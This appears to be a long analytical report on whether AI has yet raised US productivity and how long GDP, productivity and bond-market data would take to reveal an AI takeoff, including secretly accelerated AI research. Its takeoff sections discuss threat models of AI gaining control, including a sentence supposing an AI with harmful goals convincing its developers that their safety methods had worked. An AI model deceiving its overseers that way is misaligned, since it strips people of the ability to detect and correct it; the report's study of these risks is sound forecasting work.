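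The 3.7 percent was a running estimate, and less than a week later BEA published 1.4 percent. It has since cut that to 0.2.

| Estimate of productivity growth in 2025 | When | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson | Mid-February 2026 | 2.7 |
| The Economist | Late February 2026 | 1.9 |
| BLS, first official figure | March 2026 | 2.2 |
| BLS, before the annual update | September 2026 | 2.1 |
| BLS, after the annual update | November 2026 | 2.3 |

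The second estimate comes from The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, which argued against him. The official figure is now exactly halfway between the two estimates.

The employment part of Brynjolfsson's argument held up. In the March edition of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the new job counts lowered the estimates of hours worked in every quarter from the spring of 2024 to the fall of 2025, which raised measured productivity. The effect was small, since removing 403,000 jobs from about 160 million raises output per worker by 0.25 percent.

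The estimate of fourth-quarter GDP growth fell from an annualized 3.7 percent to 0.2 percent. That lowers output by about 0.9 percent for the quarter and 0.2 percent for the year, which would explain roughly half of the drop in the year's productivity growth from 2.7 to 2.3 percent. BLS's estimate of fourth-quarter productivity growth also fell, from 2.8 to 1.8 percent in under three weeks, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Labor Productivity Jumps Much Less Than Previously Estimated In Q4*.

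Productivity growth of 2.3 percent in a year is still well above 1.4 percent. But if productivity is as noisy as the earlier sections assumed, growth that high would occur in about one year in four with no change in the trend. Brynjolfsson himself said that confirming a change in the trend would take several more periods of growth. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* adds that he co-founded Workhelix, a company that helps businesses adopt AI, and that some of the GDP growth he cites may come from building data centers rather than from using AI.

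In the third quarter of 2025, output in the information and communications industries rose while employment there fell. Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, took this as a sign that AI was making a large contribution. But those industries also sell much of what companies are buying in the AI boom, so their output would have risen even if AI had made none of their own staff more productive.

### How much could AI have added by now?

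Another way in is to start from what AI does for individual workers and add it up. The Economist cites experiments in which ChatGPT cut the time for writing tasks by nearly 40 percent and AI raised consultants' productivity by 12 to 25 percent. A wider review of real workplaces found gains of 15 to 30 percent. Over the same period, the share of working hours in which people used generative AI rose from 4.1 percent in late 2024 to 5.7 percent in mid-2025. Multiplying the two gives the addition to productivity growth:

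(5.7 − 4.1) × 0.15 ≈ 0.25 points, and (5.7 − 4.1) × 0.30 ≈ 0.5 points

The Economist thinks this estimate is almost certainly too high, because it assumes that workers put all the time they save to good use. Some of that time goes into checking and fixing the AI's output. But the estimate could also be too low, since it counts only the hours when a person is using AI. An AI agent that works through the night adds output without adding to those hours, and agents have improved a great deal since mid-2025. Brynjolfsson reports that a small group of "power users" have used agents to automate whole streams of work.

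If AI adds roughly a quarter to half a percentage point, it could account for a good share of a pickup of 0.7 to 1.1 points, but that contribution would still be far too small to detect in the national figures by itself. The estimate also covers only one year, so to explain the same share of the pickup over the whole period, AI would have needed to add as much in 2023, when few firms used it.

In a survey of executives cited by The Economist, nine out of ten saw no measurable improvement in labor productivity. This is weak evidence against a gain because, as The Decoder points out, many companies cannot reliably measure the output of people who write reports or develop strategies.

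### The pickup began too early

Syverson doubts AI's role mainly because productivity growth sped up around mid-2022, before the release of ChatGPT and when AI investment was still small relative to the economy. In his paper for the Economic Innovation Group, he notes that workers were changing jobs and founding businesses at unusually high rates during the recovery from the pandemic, and that this fits the start of the acceleration better than AI does.

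The BLS figures suggest that the pickup began even earlier. Productivity grew by 2.2 percent a year from the end of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. If it has also grown by about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, then it must have grown by roughly 2 percent a year in the two and a half years before that, which is already faster than in the 2010s. The pandemic distorted the figures for those years, so they are a poor measure of the trend. But they make it harder to treat 2022 or 2023 as the year when growth picked up.

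The yearly pattern doesn't fit an AI effect especially well either. AI use rose throughout, but growth was fastest in 2024 and slowed in 2025. Even though the acceleration started early, AI could have replaced its original cause later, and Syverson thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the acceleration lasts.

### Are firms just using fewer hours?

Philip Luck of CSIS gives the most detailed explanation other than AI for the pickup in productivity growth. Labor input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly through 2025 than in 2013–2019, while output growth barely changed. Luck concludes that slower growth in hours accounts for the whole pickup.

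This is correct as arithmetic, but it doesn't identify a cause, because slower growth in hours will "account for" any rise in productivity growth whenever output growth stays the same. It also leaves unexplained why output growth held up. If labor earns two thirds of income, a slowdown of 1.3 percentage points in labor growth should have cut output growth by about 0.9 points. Something offset that effect, and AI is one possible reason.

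Luck's proposed explanation is labor hoarding. During 2020 and 2021, many firms kept more workers than they needed because they expected demand to return. Suppose a firm has 103 workers but can do the same work with 100. When it lets the extra three go, output per worker rises once, by 3 percent, without any new technology. Luck finds that growth in hours worked slowed most after 2022 in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers in 2021.

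That is good evidence that hoarding explains some of the slowdown in hours, but it is less clear whether there was enough hoarding to explain the national figures. To account for a pickup of 1.1 points a year for three years, or about 3.3 percent in total, American employers would have needed more than five million surplus workers at the start, yet in early 2022 they had a record number of unfilled jobs. A one-time gain should also have faded by now, but productivity still grew by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

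Other things could have slowed growth in hours worked and raised productivity at the same time. The Economist mentions tighter immigration policy, which removed many workers from low-productivity jobs in farming and construction and so raised average productivity, as job losses did in 2020.

CSIS also compares the present with the 1990s, when output growth rose to about 5 percent a year. Today's numbers look more like the recovery after 2009, when productivity rose because firms cut hours. According to BLS, though, hours rose by 1.0 percent in 2023, did not change in 2024 and rose by 0.4 percent in 2025, so CSIS goes too far when it describes them as falling. A technology that replaces workers might also produce numbers more like those after 2009 than those of the 1990s, since firms would use it partly to make the same output with fewer people.

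### The utilization adjustment

Output per hour can rise because people work harder or because machines run for more of the day. If orders pick up and warehouse staff pack 5 percent more parcels an hour, both labor productivity and total factor productivity go up, though nothing about the warehouse has improved. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) tries to remove this effect:

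growth of technology = growth of total factor productivity − growth of utilization

Utilization here means labor effort and how long capital is in use each week. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, uses the adjusted series to break down growth in output per hour, which the table shows in percentage points a year. Li says only that the earlier contribution of capital and utilization was a little over half the recent one, so that figure and the one below it are approximate.

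| | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital per hour and utilization | About 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Workers' skills and experience | About 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Technology | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **Output per hour** | **1.5** | **2.5** |

Technology contributes only 0.2 points of the one-point pickup. It contributed 2 points a year in the boom of 1996–2004. Over the four quarters to mid-2026, total factor productivity grew by 1.1 percent, but utilization rose by about 1.5 percent and technology fell by 0.4 percent.

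Li's figures are strong evidence against the claim that AI has already made the whole economy more efficient. They are weaker evidence against the claim that AI has raised output per hour, because some of the extra capital is AI equipment. The capital contribution also reflects slower growth in hours worked, not just an investment boom. CSIS finds that capital has grown more slowly than in 2013–2019. Capital per hour can still rise because growth in hours has slowed even more.

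The adjustment is also rough, because effort can't be observed directly and the method infers it largely from changes in average hours per worker. If firms cut part-time jobs because AI does the work, average hours rise, and the method would attribute some of AI's contribution to harder work. The quarterly results are also hard to take literally. They show technology improving at a rate of 2.35 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and getting worse at a rate of more than 2 percent in each of the first two quarters of 2026, when businesses presumably didn't lose any know-how. The series dates from August, and BEA has since raised its estimates of GDP growth for both 2026 quarters, so the 0.4 percent fall may well shrink or disappear.

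The adjusted figures also looked unimpressive early in the last boom. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applies the bank's switching model to each series. At the end of 2025, the model gives a 57 percent probability of a high-growth regime using labor productivity and 21 percent using the adjusted series. With data ending in 1997, when the boom was already under way, the probability was also higher using labor productivity, but neither result was conclusive. The low probability from the adjusted series is therefore weak evidence against a new boom. The mixed results aren't evidence for a boom either, because they would also appear in a false alarm.

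### Have heavy users of AI gained more?

National figures combine any effect of AI with everything else that changed at the same time, so comparing industries is more promising. If AI is raising productivity, productivity growth should have increased most in the industries that use AI most. At least five groups of economists have made this comparison, including Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, for the Kansas City Fed.

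| Study | Measure of productivity | Measure of AI use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syverson | Change in each sector's contribution to national growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25 | Share of firms using AI in 2025, weighted by employment | Positive link, but it could be chance |
| Li | The same, between 2006–19 and 2024–25 | Census Bureau surveys | Professional services contributed more, but information, finance and education did not |
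| CSIS | Change in each industry's growth after 2022, through 2024 | Six measures of exposure to AI | No link with any of them |
| Highfill and Samuels of BEA | Growth in 61 industries in 2022–23, compared with their earlier trends | Top quarter of sectors by AI use in 2022 | Total factor productivity grew about 2 points faster, labor productivity about 1 point |
| Çakır Melek and Miller | Growth in each industry since late 2022 | AI adoption | Positive link that explains little of the national pickup |

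Syverson's result depends heavily on one sector, retail, which sped up a lot but uses little AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as large and much less likely to be due to chance. He warns that dropping it means "treading on thin statistical ice", and he is right, because anyone can strengthen a correlation by removing the point that fits worst. Retail is also an odd sector to leave out of a test of a new technology, because much of the revival of the 1990s came from retailers that used computers to reorganize their logistics.

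Any such test is weak because there are so few sectors. With 20 sectors, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, so AI use alone would have to explain about a fifth of the variation between sectors. Li uses similar data and emphasizes the exceptions. The two results are compatible with each other and with either a small AI effect or none.

CSIS uses finer industry detail and a wider range of AI measures, including one that draws on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None of the six measures predicts which industries cut back on hours or sped up. When Luck includes both labor hoarding and AI exposure in the same regression, hoarding still predicts the slowdown in hours, but AI exposure does not.

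But the data stop in 2024, the last year covered by the newest detailed accounts (BEA 2026), and even a useful technology might not have shown up by then. Suppose workers in heavy-use industries used AI for 10 percent of their hours, workers elsewhere used it for 2 percent, and both groups saved a fifth of that time. The first group would gain 2 percent and the second 0.4 percent. Spread over two years, the difference is 0.8 points a year, which is hard to detect when industries' growth rates often differ by several points. Luck similarly says the result rules out only effects large enough to change whole industries' figures by 2024.

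### BEA's two studies

The strongest result in favor of AI comes from the *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. Highfill and Samuels use a difference-in-difference model, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. If growth in heavy-use industries went from 1 to 3 percent and growth elsewhere went from 1 to 1.5, the estimated effect would be 2 − 0.5, or 1.5 points. Their model is

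*y* = industry effect + year effect + β × (heavy AI use × 2022 or later) + error

Here *y* is productivity growth in one industry and year. The industry effect removes lasting differences between industries, and the year effect removes changes shared by all industries in a given year. β is the extra productivity growth of heavy users after 2021.

A β of 2 points for total factor productivity is surprisingly large. In 2022, 5.2 percent of firms used AI, and a sector counted as a heavy user if at least 7.1 percent of its firms did. If firms with AI produced a tenth of a sector's output and the other firms gained nothing, the firms with AI would have had to raise their productivity by an extra 20 percent a year to account for the 2 points. Most of the period also came before businesses had much access to generative AI.

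The result also depends on the choice of year. When Highfill and Samuels define heavy users by their AI use in 2018, the productivity effects are no longer statistically significant. Both definitions include information, real estate, professional services and company management, and the only change is that finance replaces education. Since the effect is no longer significant after one substitution, it is probably not a general effect of AI. The model also assumes that other shocks hit both groups equally, which is doubtful for 2022 and 2023, when interest rates rose steeply and must have affected real estate more than most industries.

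Both versions do find that labor contributed less to growth in heavy-use industries. Workers under 25 gained employment there relative to those aged 25 to 44, but Brynjolfsson's own research found that AI was harming the youngest workers most in the most exposed occupations. The BEA data end in 2023, so both findings could be true.

Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, apply the same model to prices. They find that prices rose about 2 percentage points a year more slowly in heavy-use industries, and this time the result survives the switch to 2018. Labor's share of costs also fell more there. This looks like separate confirmation but mostly isn't, because in these accounts

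growth of output price = growth of input costs − growth of total factor productivity

An industry with productivity growth 2 points higher and the same input costs will always have price growth 2 points lower. The period is also a problem because fuel, food and freight prices swung widely in 2022 and 2023, and none of those industries uses AI heavily. Highfill and Samuels make no causal claim.

Another BEA paper found, according to TechInformed, that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

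### What would change minds?

The next rounds of industry data should be much more informative because AI use has grown. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function around the end of 2025, and those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Any real effect of AI should be several times larger in the data for 2026 than for 2023.

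Skeptics would be most persuaded by a productivity gain that is concentrated in industries that use AI heavily and that survives two annual updates. Economists should rank industries by AI use before seeing the productivity figures, so that the results can't influence how they treat industries such as retail. The updates matter because they can revise the figures for different parts of the economy in opposite directions. The 2026 update raised 2025 productivity growth in the nonfarm business sector as a whole from 2.1 to 2.3 percent, but lowered it for nonfinancial corporations, which produce about half of GDP, from 2.9 to 2.1 percent. The second update to the 2026 growth figures is due in September 2028.

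Luck should also change his mind if output grows much faster than it used to while hours grow normally, as in the 1990s. Output grew that fast in the third quarter of 2026, but employers added only 63,000 jobs a month, and one quarter is weak evidence. Technology growth near 2 percent for two or three years in the San Francisco Fed's series, which is adjusted for utilization, would answer the objection about utilization.

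The hoarding and AI explanations imply different rates of productivity growth once hiring recovers. If growth then drops back to around 1.5 percent while AI use keeps rising, Luck's explanation will look much more plausible. A drop that coincided with the end of the data center boom would suggest that building data centers had mattered more than using AI.

Proponents of the J-curve could reply that the gains are still coming, but Brynjolfsson can no longer rely much on that defense because he has said they began in 2025. If measured productivity is still growing at its 2010s pace in 2028, he will have been wrong about at least the date.

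## How long would the whole delay be for takeoffs of different kinds?

If the US economy suddenly began to grow by 20 or 30 percent a year, economists could confirm it from GDP figures within ten months. They might need more than a decade to confirm a rise of one percentage point in productivity growth. If AI research sped up tenfold inside companies that kept their best models to themselves, the speedup might not appear in GDP while the secrecy lasted.

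### The shortest possible wait

BEA publishes its first estimate for a full quarter of faster growth four to seven months after the change begins, and its first estimate for a second full quarter seven to ten months after. If growth jumps on January 1, the first full quarter ends on March 31, and BEA publishes its advance estimate at the end of April, four months after the jump. If growth jumps a week into January, the first full quarter runs from April to June, and BEA publishes that estimate at the end of July, almost seven months after the jump.

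Analysts would want a second quarter of data in case the first showed only a rebound, like the one in 2020. Productivity figures come out a week or two after GDP figures. A government shutdown like the one in 2025 could add nearly two months to the delay.

### Adding up the delays

The table measures delays from when growth changes. The third column allows up to three months for a new quarter to begin, three months for each quarter of data needed to tell a new trend from noise, and one month for publication. The fourth column is the further wait for two annual updates, which BEA completes 21 to 30 months after a quarter ends. The industry accounts that economists need to trace growth to AI normally come out during that wait, so they don't add to the delay.

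| Change | Quarters needed | Months until BEA or BLS publishes them | Further wait, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises by 1 point | 56 | (0 to 3) + 168 + 1 = 169 to 172 | 20 to 29 | 189 to 201 months, or about 16 to 17 years |
| Productivity growth rises by 3 points | 6 | (0 to 3) + 18 + 1 = 19 to 22 | 20 to 29 | 39 to 51 months, or about 3 to 4 years |
| The economy grows 20–30% a year | 2 | (0 to 3) + 6 + 1 = 7 to 10 | None | 7 to 10 months |
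| AI research runs ten times faster, but companies hold back their best models | None until the models raise output | Time held back + time to spread + one of the waits above | Depends on the effect on growth | No upper limit |

The total estimated for a 1-point rise is probably too long, because people act on weaker evidence than the test requires. Forecasters recognized the computer boom, a rise of about 1.5 points, in four to five years, while the test would have taken six. If their wait also varies with the inverse square of the rise, they would need 9 to 11 years to recognize a 1-point rise. A boom as long as the one from 1995 to 2004 would be over or nearly over by then.

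In less than two years, economists could make a provisional case that a 3-point rise had occurred, and a central bank might act on that. To tell whether AI was responsible, economists would have to wait for the industry accounts.

If growth reached 20 to 30 percent a year, analysts would not need to wait for revisions, because BEA's typical revision of 1.2 percentage points would hardly matter. Output would be 10 to 14 percent higher after two quarters. Analysts could rule out a rebound by checking whether output had passed its previous peak. They would also have few other causes to consider. Kokotajlo doubts that fusion power, space mining or 3D printing could speed up world growth in the next twenty years.

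None of the first three totals includes the lag between an improvement in AI and the change in growth. For electricity and computers, that lag lasted decades. Even a two-year lag would be longer than the whole statistical delay for growth of 20 to 30 percent.

### Why a hidden acceleration has no upper limit

Once the whole economy is growing at 20 to 30 percent, the remaining delay depends on BEA's release schedule. Mismeasurement could lengthen it only if the statistics missed nearly all of the growth. If true growth were 25 percent and the statistics missed two thirds of the increase, measured growth would still be almost 8 points above trend, enough to pass the test in one quarter.

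When a company keeps its best models to itself, it chooses the longest part of the delay. BEA values the research at cost, so the figures don't change until somebody uses the models to produce something for sale. Suppose a company holds a model back for a year, other firms take another year to adopt it, and the economy then grows by 25 percent a year. The growth would take another 7 to 10 months to show in the statistics, for a total of 31 to 34 months. If the model raises productivity growth by only 3 percentage points, the total is more than five years. A government that ordered the company to keep the model secret could extend the delay indefinitely in either case.

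The company would not necessarily need to buy more equipment, a purchase that might have revealed what was happening. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, if AI systems of expert ability need no more computing to run than today's. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, but even 2 million is far more than the few thousand people who work in research at such companies.

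However, much of that computing now serves customers. A company that switched it to research would lose sales, and GDP might even fall slightly.

### How long might a research acceleration last?

Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly research could speed up once AI does all of it. They treat progress as growth in software quality, *A*, which roughly means how much a company can do with a given amount of computing:

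growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra progress comes from more researchers, β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and *c* sets the initial pace. Averaging estimates for three areas of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the pace by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 percent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take 17 months. By then, progress that would have taken a year at the initial pace takes about five weeks.

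The table compares this path with BEA's calendar.

| Doublings since full automation | Months passed | Pace of progress compared with the start | Full quarters of GDP published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1.3 times | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | 7.9 | 1.7 times | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 2.2 times | 2 or 3 |
| 6 | 15.1 | 5 times | 3 or 4 |
| 9 | 17.2 | 11 times | 4 or 5 |

Research would reach ten times its old speed before economists had the six quarters of data they need, even if the company sold every new model immediately and productivity growth rose by 3 points right away. Most of the acceleration happens near the end of the period, so a few months' delay in the data matters much more then than at the beginning.

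The 17-month estimate is far from certain. Progress speeds up only if λ/β is above 1, and the central estimates of this ratio range from 1.2 to 1.9. For two of the three research areas, the 90 percent interval also includes values below 1, at which progress slows down. The estimates come from years when AI companies were rapidly adding computers, and some of the gains credited to better ideas may have come from the extra hardware, which would make the estimated ratio too high.

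A shortage of computing could also stop the acceleration. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines how far researchers' labor can replace computing in experiments. If labor can't replace much of it, a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for computing. Chan and colleagues think that if experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the available data rule out an explosion driven by software alone. But nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that way, since researchers can already predict some large-scale results from small experiments.

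Training time is another limit. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that models of this kind neglect the "generation time", the time one trip around the feedback loop takes. He shows that capabilities can't rise toward infinity by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks rapidly toward zero. Generation time can also limit less extreme growth. At ten times the original pace, software quality doubles about every two weeks, but a large training run can take three months or more. If each round of improvement needed a new run, each would have to make software about 100 times better to keep up that pace. Companies can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, which shortens the loop, but it is unclear by how much.

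Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff at the research group Forethought, gave a much wider range of durations in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023). He estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20 percent of tasks to 100 percent, assuming it gets there by 2100.

| Time from 20% to 100% | Probability for cognitive tasks in the world economy | Probability for AI research and development |
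|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | About 25% | About 10% |
| Under 3 years | About 50% | About 30% |
| Under 10 years | About 80% | About 70% |

The first set of probabilities is higher because Davidson expects that by the time AI can do 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks, it will be doing more than 20 percent of AI research and speeding up its own development.

On these odds, there is about a 30 percent chance that AI research would go from one-fifth to full automation before economists could confirm a 3-point rise in productivity growth. There is also about a 30 percent chance that this transition would take more than ten years, which would leave much more time for the effects to reach GDP. AI research may already have passed the one-fifth mark. Anthropic estimates that Claude leads more than 20 percent of its research, but that estimate covers only one company, and Davidson's measure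 weights tasks by what people earn doing them.

### Would growth speed up before it was too late?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects some warning in the economy. He calls an AI takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year.

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can do the same work as people and its output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to producing three times as much. If human output grows by 2 percent a year, the path is:

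| Year | Growth in world output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | 23% |
| 4 | 52% |
| 5 | 101% |

Output slightly more than doubles over the first four years, so the criterion is met. Growth in the second year is far enough above trend for two quarters of data to confirm it, so governments with statistics like BEA's would know by the end of that year. They would then have two years before the first one-year doubling began. If AI output instead grew tenfold a year, growth would go from 11 to 85 to 451 percent in successive years. GDP figures would confirm the 11 percent growth only two to five months before the 85 percent year began.

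Past growth offers some support for a gradual path. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* lists how long world output took to double each time since 5000 BC. Each doubling took at least about a third as long as the one before, although AI Impacts found a possible exception around the start of farming. Christiano's best guess in 2017 was that each doubling would take half as long as the last, while Davidson expects a few sharper steps. Estimates of output in the distant past are very rough, and none of the past accelerations involved a technology that could improve itself.

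**Would a weaker AI already be useful?** Christiano reasons that before developers have an extremely powerful AI, they will have a slightly worse one that already has a large effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, debated this with him in 2021. Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse AI will come first, but not that its effect will be nearly as large. He argues that small differences can have large effects. Chimpanzees, for example, have most of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Similarly, a nuclear chain reaction dies out if each neutron leads to 0.999 more on average, but keeps growing if it leads to 1.001.

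Christiano replies that AI developers are trying to make useful products, whereas evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. He predicted "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", and progress since then has looked much like that. In 2021 he said the best coding model was still not useful. Five years and a long series of products later, AI writes most of the code at the companies that build it. This is good evidence that progress has been gradual so far, but weaker evidence about what happens after AI takes over its own development, which is when Yudkowsky expects progress to stop being gradual.

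A company with a very capable AI would have a strong reason to sell it widely, because customers would pay a lot for it. Christiano argues that if a project can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have spent half as much to train one that would radically transform the world, and earned enormous profits for those six months.

Kokotajlo points out that even if nobody hoarded the technology, the first very capable AI could be too expensive for ordinary work. A system that cost a million dollars a day might be well worth it to a political faction, but it could not replace millions of workers until it cost less than they did.

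The commercial argument seems strong while companies compete and need revenue to pay for their computers, but it doesn't establish that GDP would give a warning. Six months of sales would be obvious in a company's accounts. Even if the whole economy responded at once, though, BEA would need seven to ten months from the start of those sales to publish GDP for two full quarters.

Yudkowsky expects regulation to prevent most of AI's effect on GDP. AI can't build houses where the law forbids it, and a vaccine designed in an hour still has to go through the same approval process. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* adds that rules that keep AI out of housing or medicine probably wouldn't keep it out of AI safety research, so AI could be very useful in one field while GDP stayed on trend.

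Christiano told Kokotajlo that AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier technologies, so companies could deploy them before much better versions arrived. Each argument is persuasive for different industries. Regulation could hold back construction and medicine for years, but it is a poor explanation for a lack of growth in software or advertising, where a firm can release a new product without anyone's permission.

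Physical limits alone would probably not keep the effects of a very capable AI that everyone could use from showing in GDP. In Davidson's growth model, even unlimited cognitive labor raises GDP only about fourfold until the economy gets more equipment or better technology, but economists would easily notice an increase that large.

**Could something irreversible happen first?** Kokotajlo mainly objects that growth is the wrong thing to watch. He cares about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. The AI capabilities that bring about that point could differ from those that speed up the economy, and there is no particular reason to expect the two sets to arrive together or take effect equally fast.

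Firms have to design products, test them and build factories before world growth can speed up, but an AI or the people using it might gain political or military control just by persuading a few officials or winning a short conflict. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI with harmful goals might need to do even less, such as convince its developers that their safety methods had worked.

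Kokotajlo also points out that European powers controlled the oceans and most of the Americas by 1700, while world growth did not take off until around 1850. In the comments under *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, a reader objected that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population had been growing by about 0.14 percent a year for centuries. A population growing at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000 would have multiplied more than 4,000 times. Kokotajlo conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported his view less than he had thought, and that the GDP of the most advanced countries is a better guide than world GDP. Nobody published either figure in 1700, so we can't tell from this example what an observer with modern statistics would have noticed.

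Christiano's criterion for a slow takeoff could be met and still give no useful warning. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a government takes over the country's largest computing centers and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 an hour to run. It soon outmaneuvers its opponents but is too expensive to change the economy quickly, so world output later doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The takeoff counts as slow even though the point of no return came before the growth.

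Kokotajlo makes a good case that it is uncertain whether the point of no return would come before or after growth speeds up, and that is enough to make GDP an unreliable warning. In a later review of his own post, he says the point of no return will probably come first. His list of scenarios doesn't show that, because many scenarios can still have a small total probability. Christiano was not persuaded and still expected growth to speed up first.

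### Could interest rates give an earlier signal?

Interest rates change every day, and statisticians never revise them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise well before a takeoff if investors expect one. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now. People who expect to be dead have no reason at all. In either case, borrowers have to offer more to attract savings. In a simple version of the theory,

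real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + (γ × growth of consumption)

where γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If impatience is 1 percent, γ is 1 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the rate is about 3 percent. If investors were sure that growth would be 2 percent for five years and then 30 percent for five, average growth would be 16 percent and the ten-year rate about 17 percent.

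Investors are never that sure, and a modest probability has a much smaller effect. Suppose they see a 10 percent chance that within ten years AI will kill everyone or make everyone so rich that a bond no longer matters. They would pay about 10 percent less for a ten-year bond, which raises its annual yield by only 1.1 percentage points. A 50 percent chance would raise it by about 7 points.

Chow and colleagues test the link between real interest rates and later growth, using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and inflation forecasts for 89 countries. Higher real rates tend to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. The evidence is limited because the British bond data start in 1985, so they cover fewer than two separate 20-year periods. It also comes from ordinary growth rates, so applying it to growth of 30 percent is a big extrapolation.

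In January 2023, Chow and colleagues concluded from low 30- to 50-year real rates that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the markets were badly wrong. More recently, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab has described ten-year real rates as elevated but not decisively outside their historical range, which rules out anything like 17 percent. A 1-point effect could be present without anyone being able to identify it, because real rates also move with government deficits, foreign demand for US bonds, borrowing to build data centers and monetary policy. In 2022, real ten-year yields rose by more than 2 points as the Federal Reserve fought inflation. In the calculation above, a rise of that size would mean a roughly 20 percent chance that AI would end the world or make everyone rich within ten years.

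The signal could even point the wrong way. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied 15 AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that Treasury yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around them. In their model, this means that investors came to expect slower growth, a lower chance of an extreme outcome, or both. The fall could also be partly a coincidence, because three of the releases came in November and early December 2023, when yields were dropping because investors expected the Federal Reserve to cut rates. Their significance test assumes that release dates are as good as random, and the sample of 15 events is small.

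A government also can't tell from bond prices whether to expect disaster or abundance, since a bond would be worthless to its owner in either case. The government would respond very differently to the two.

Uncertainty can lower interest rates even when people expect growth on average. Suppose AI is equally likely to triple a person's income or halve it, so that average income rises by 75 percent. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, a dollar in the future is worth ½ × ⅓ + ½ × 2, or about 1.17 times as much as a dollar today. The person therefore wants to save more, and interest rates fall. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6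 to over 20 percent, so risky assets might be more informative than bonds.

The kind of growth matters too. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues, against Chow and colleagues, that "economic growth" is not really one thing. If AI mainly brings products that nobody can buy yet, such as treatments for aging, people might save for them instead of spending more now.

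A large rise in long-term real rates with no obvious cause would still be worth investigating, and it could come years before the GDP data changed. But a breakthrough that a company kept secret would not show up in bond yields or share prices.

### What quiet figures mean for governments

Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that growth of 20 to 30 percent began a year ago. If the GDP figures then look normal, it can almost dismiss the idea. Normal figures might have a 1 percent chance of appearing if growth had jumped and a 95 percent chance otherwise, so seeing them would cut the probability of a jump to about 0.1 percent. Suppose instead that the government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a company has secretly made its AI research ten times faster. Normal figures are about equally likely whether or not this has happened, so the probability should stay at 10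 percent.

A lack of acceleration in GDP is therefore compatible with two very different situations. AI might be spreading slowly through the economy, which would give governments years to adjust taxes, training and regulation, or one company or country might be gaining a sudden military or strategic lead. Waiting for faster growth before acting would suit the first situation but could be disastrous in the second.

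A small lead could become a large one quickly. If two countries remain six months apart while both speed up tenfold, the gap between them grows from half a year of progress to five years, measured at today's pace. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest advantage in military research into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, and that rivals who feared this might attack first. New missiles or drones would have to be built in factories, which could show up in production data, but a country could improve its cyberweapons on computers it already had.

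The advantage might not last. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI asks how capable AI would have to be to upset deterrence and how quickly rivals could catch up. If rivals could copy a new system within months, or if AI helped defenders more than attackers, a secret lead would be less dangerous. AI might also become superhuman in a few fields long before it became superhuman in general. Governments can't judge any of this from national output figures.

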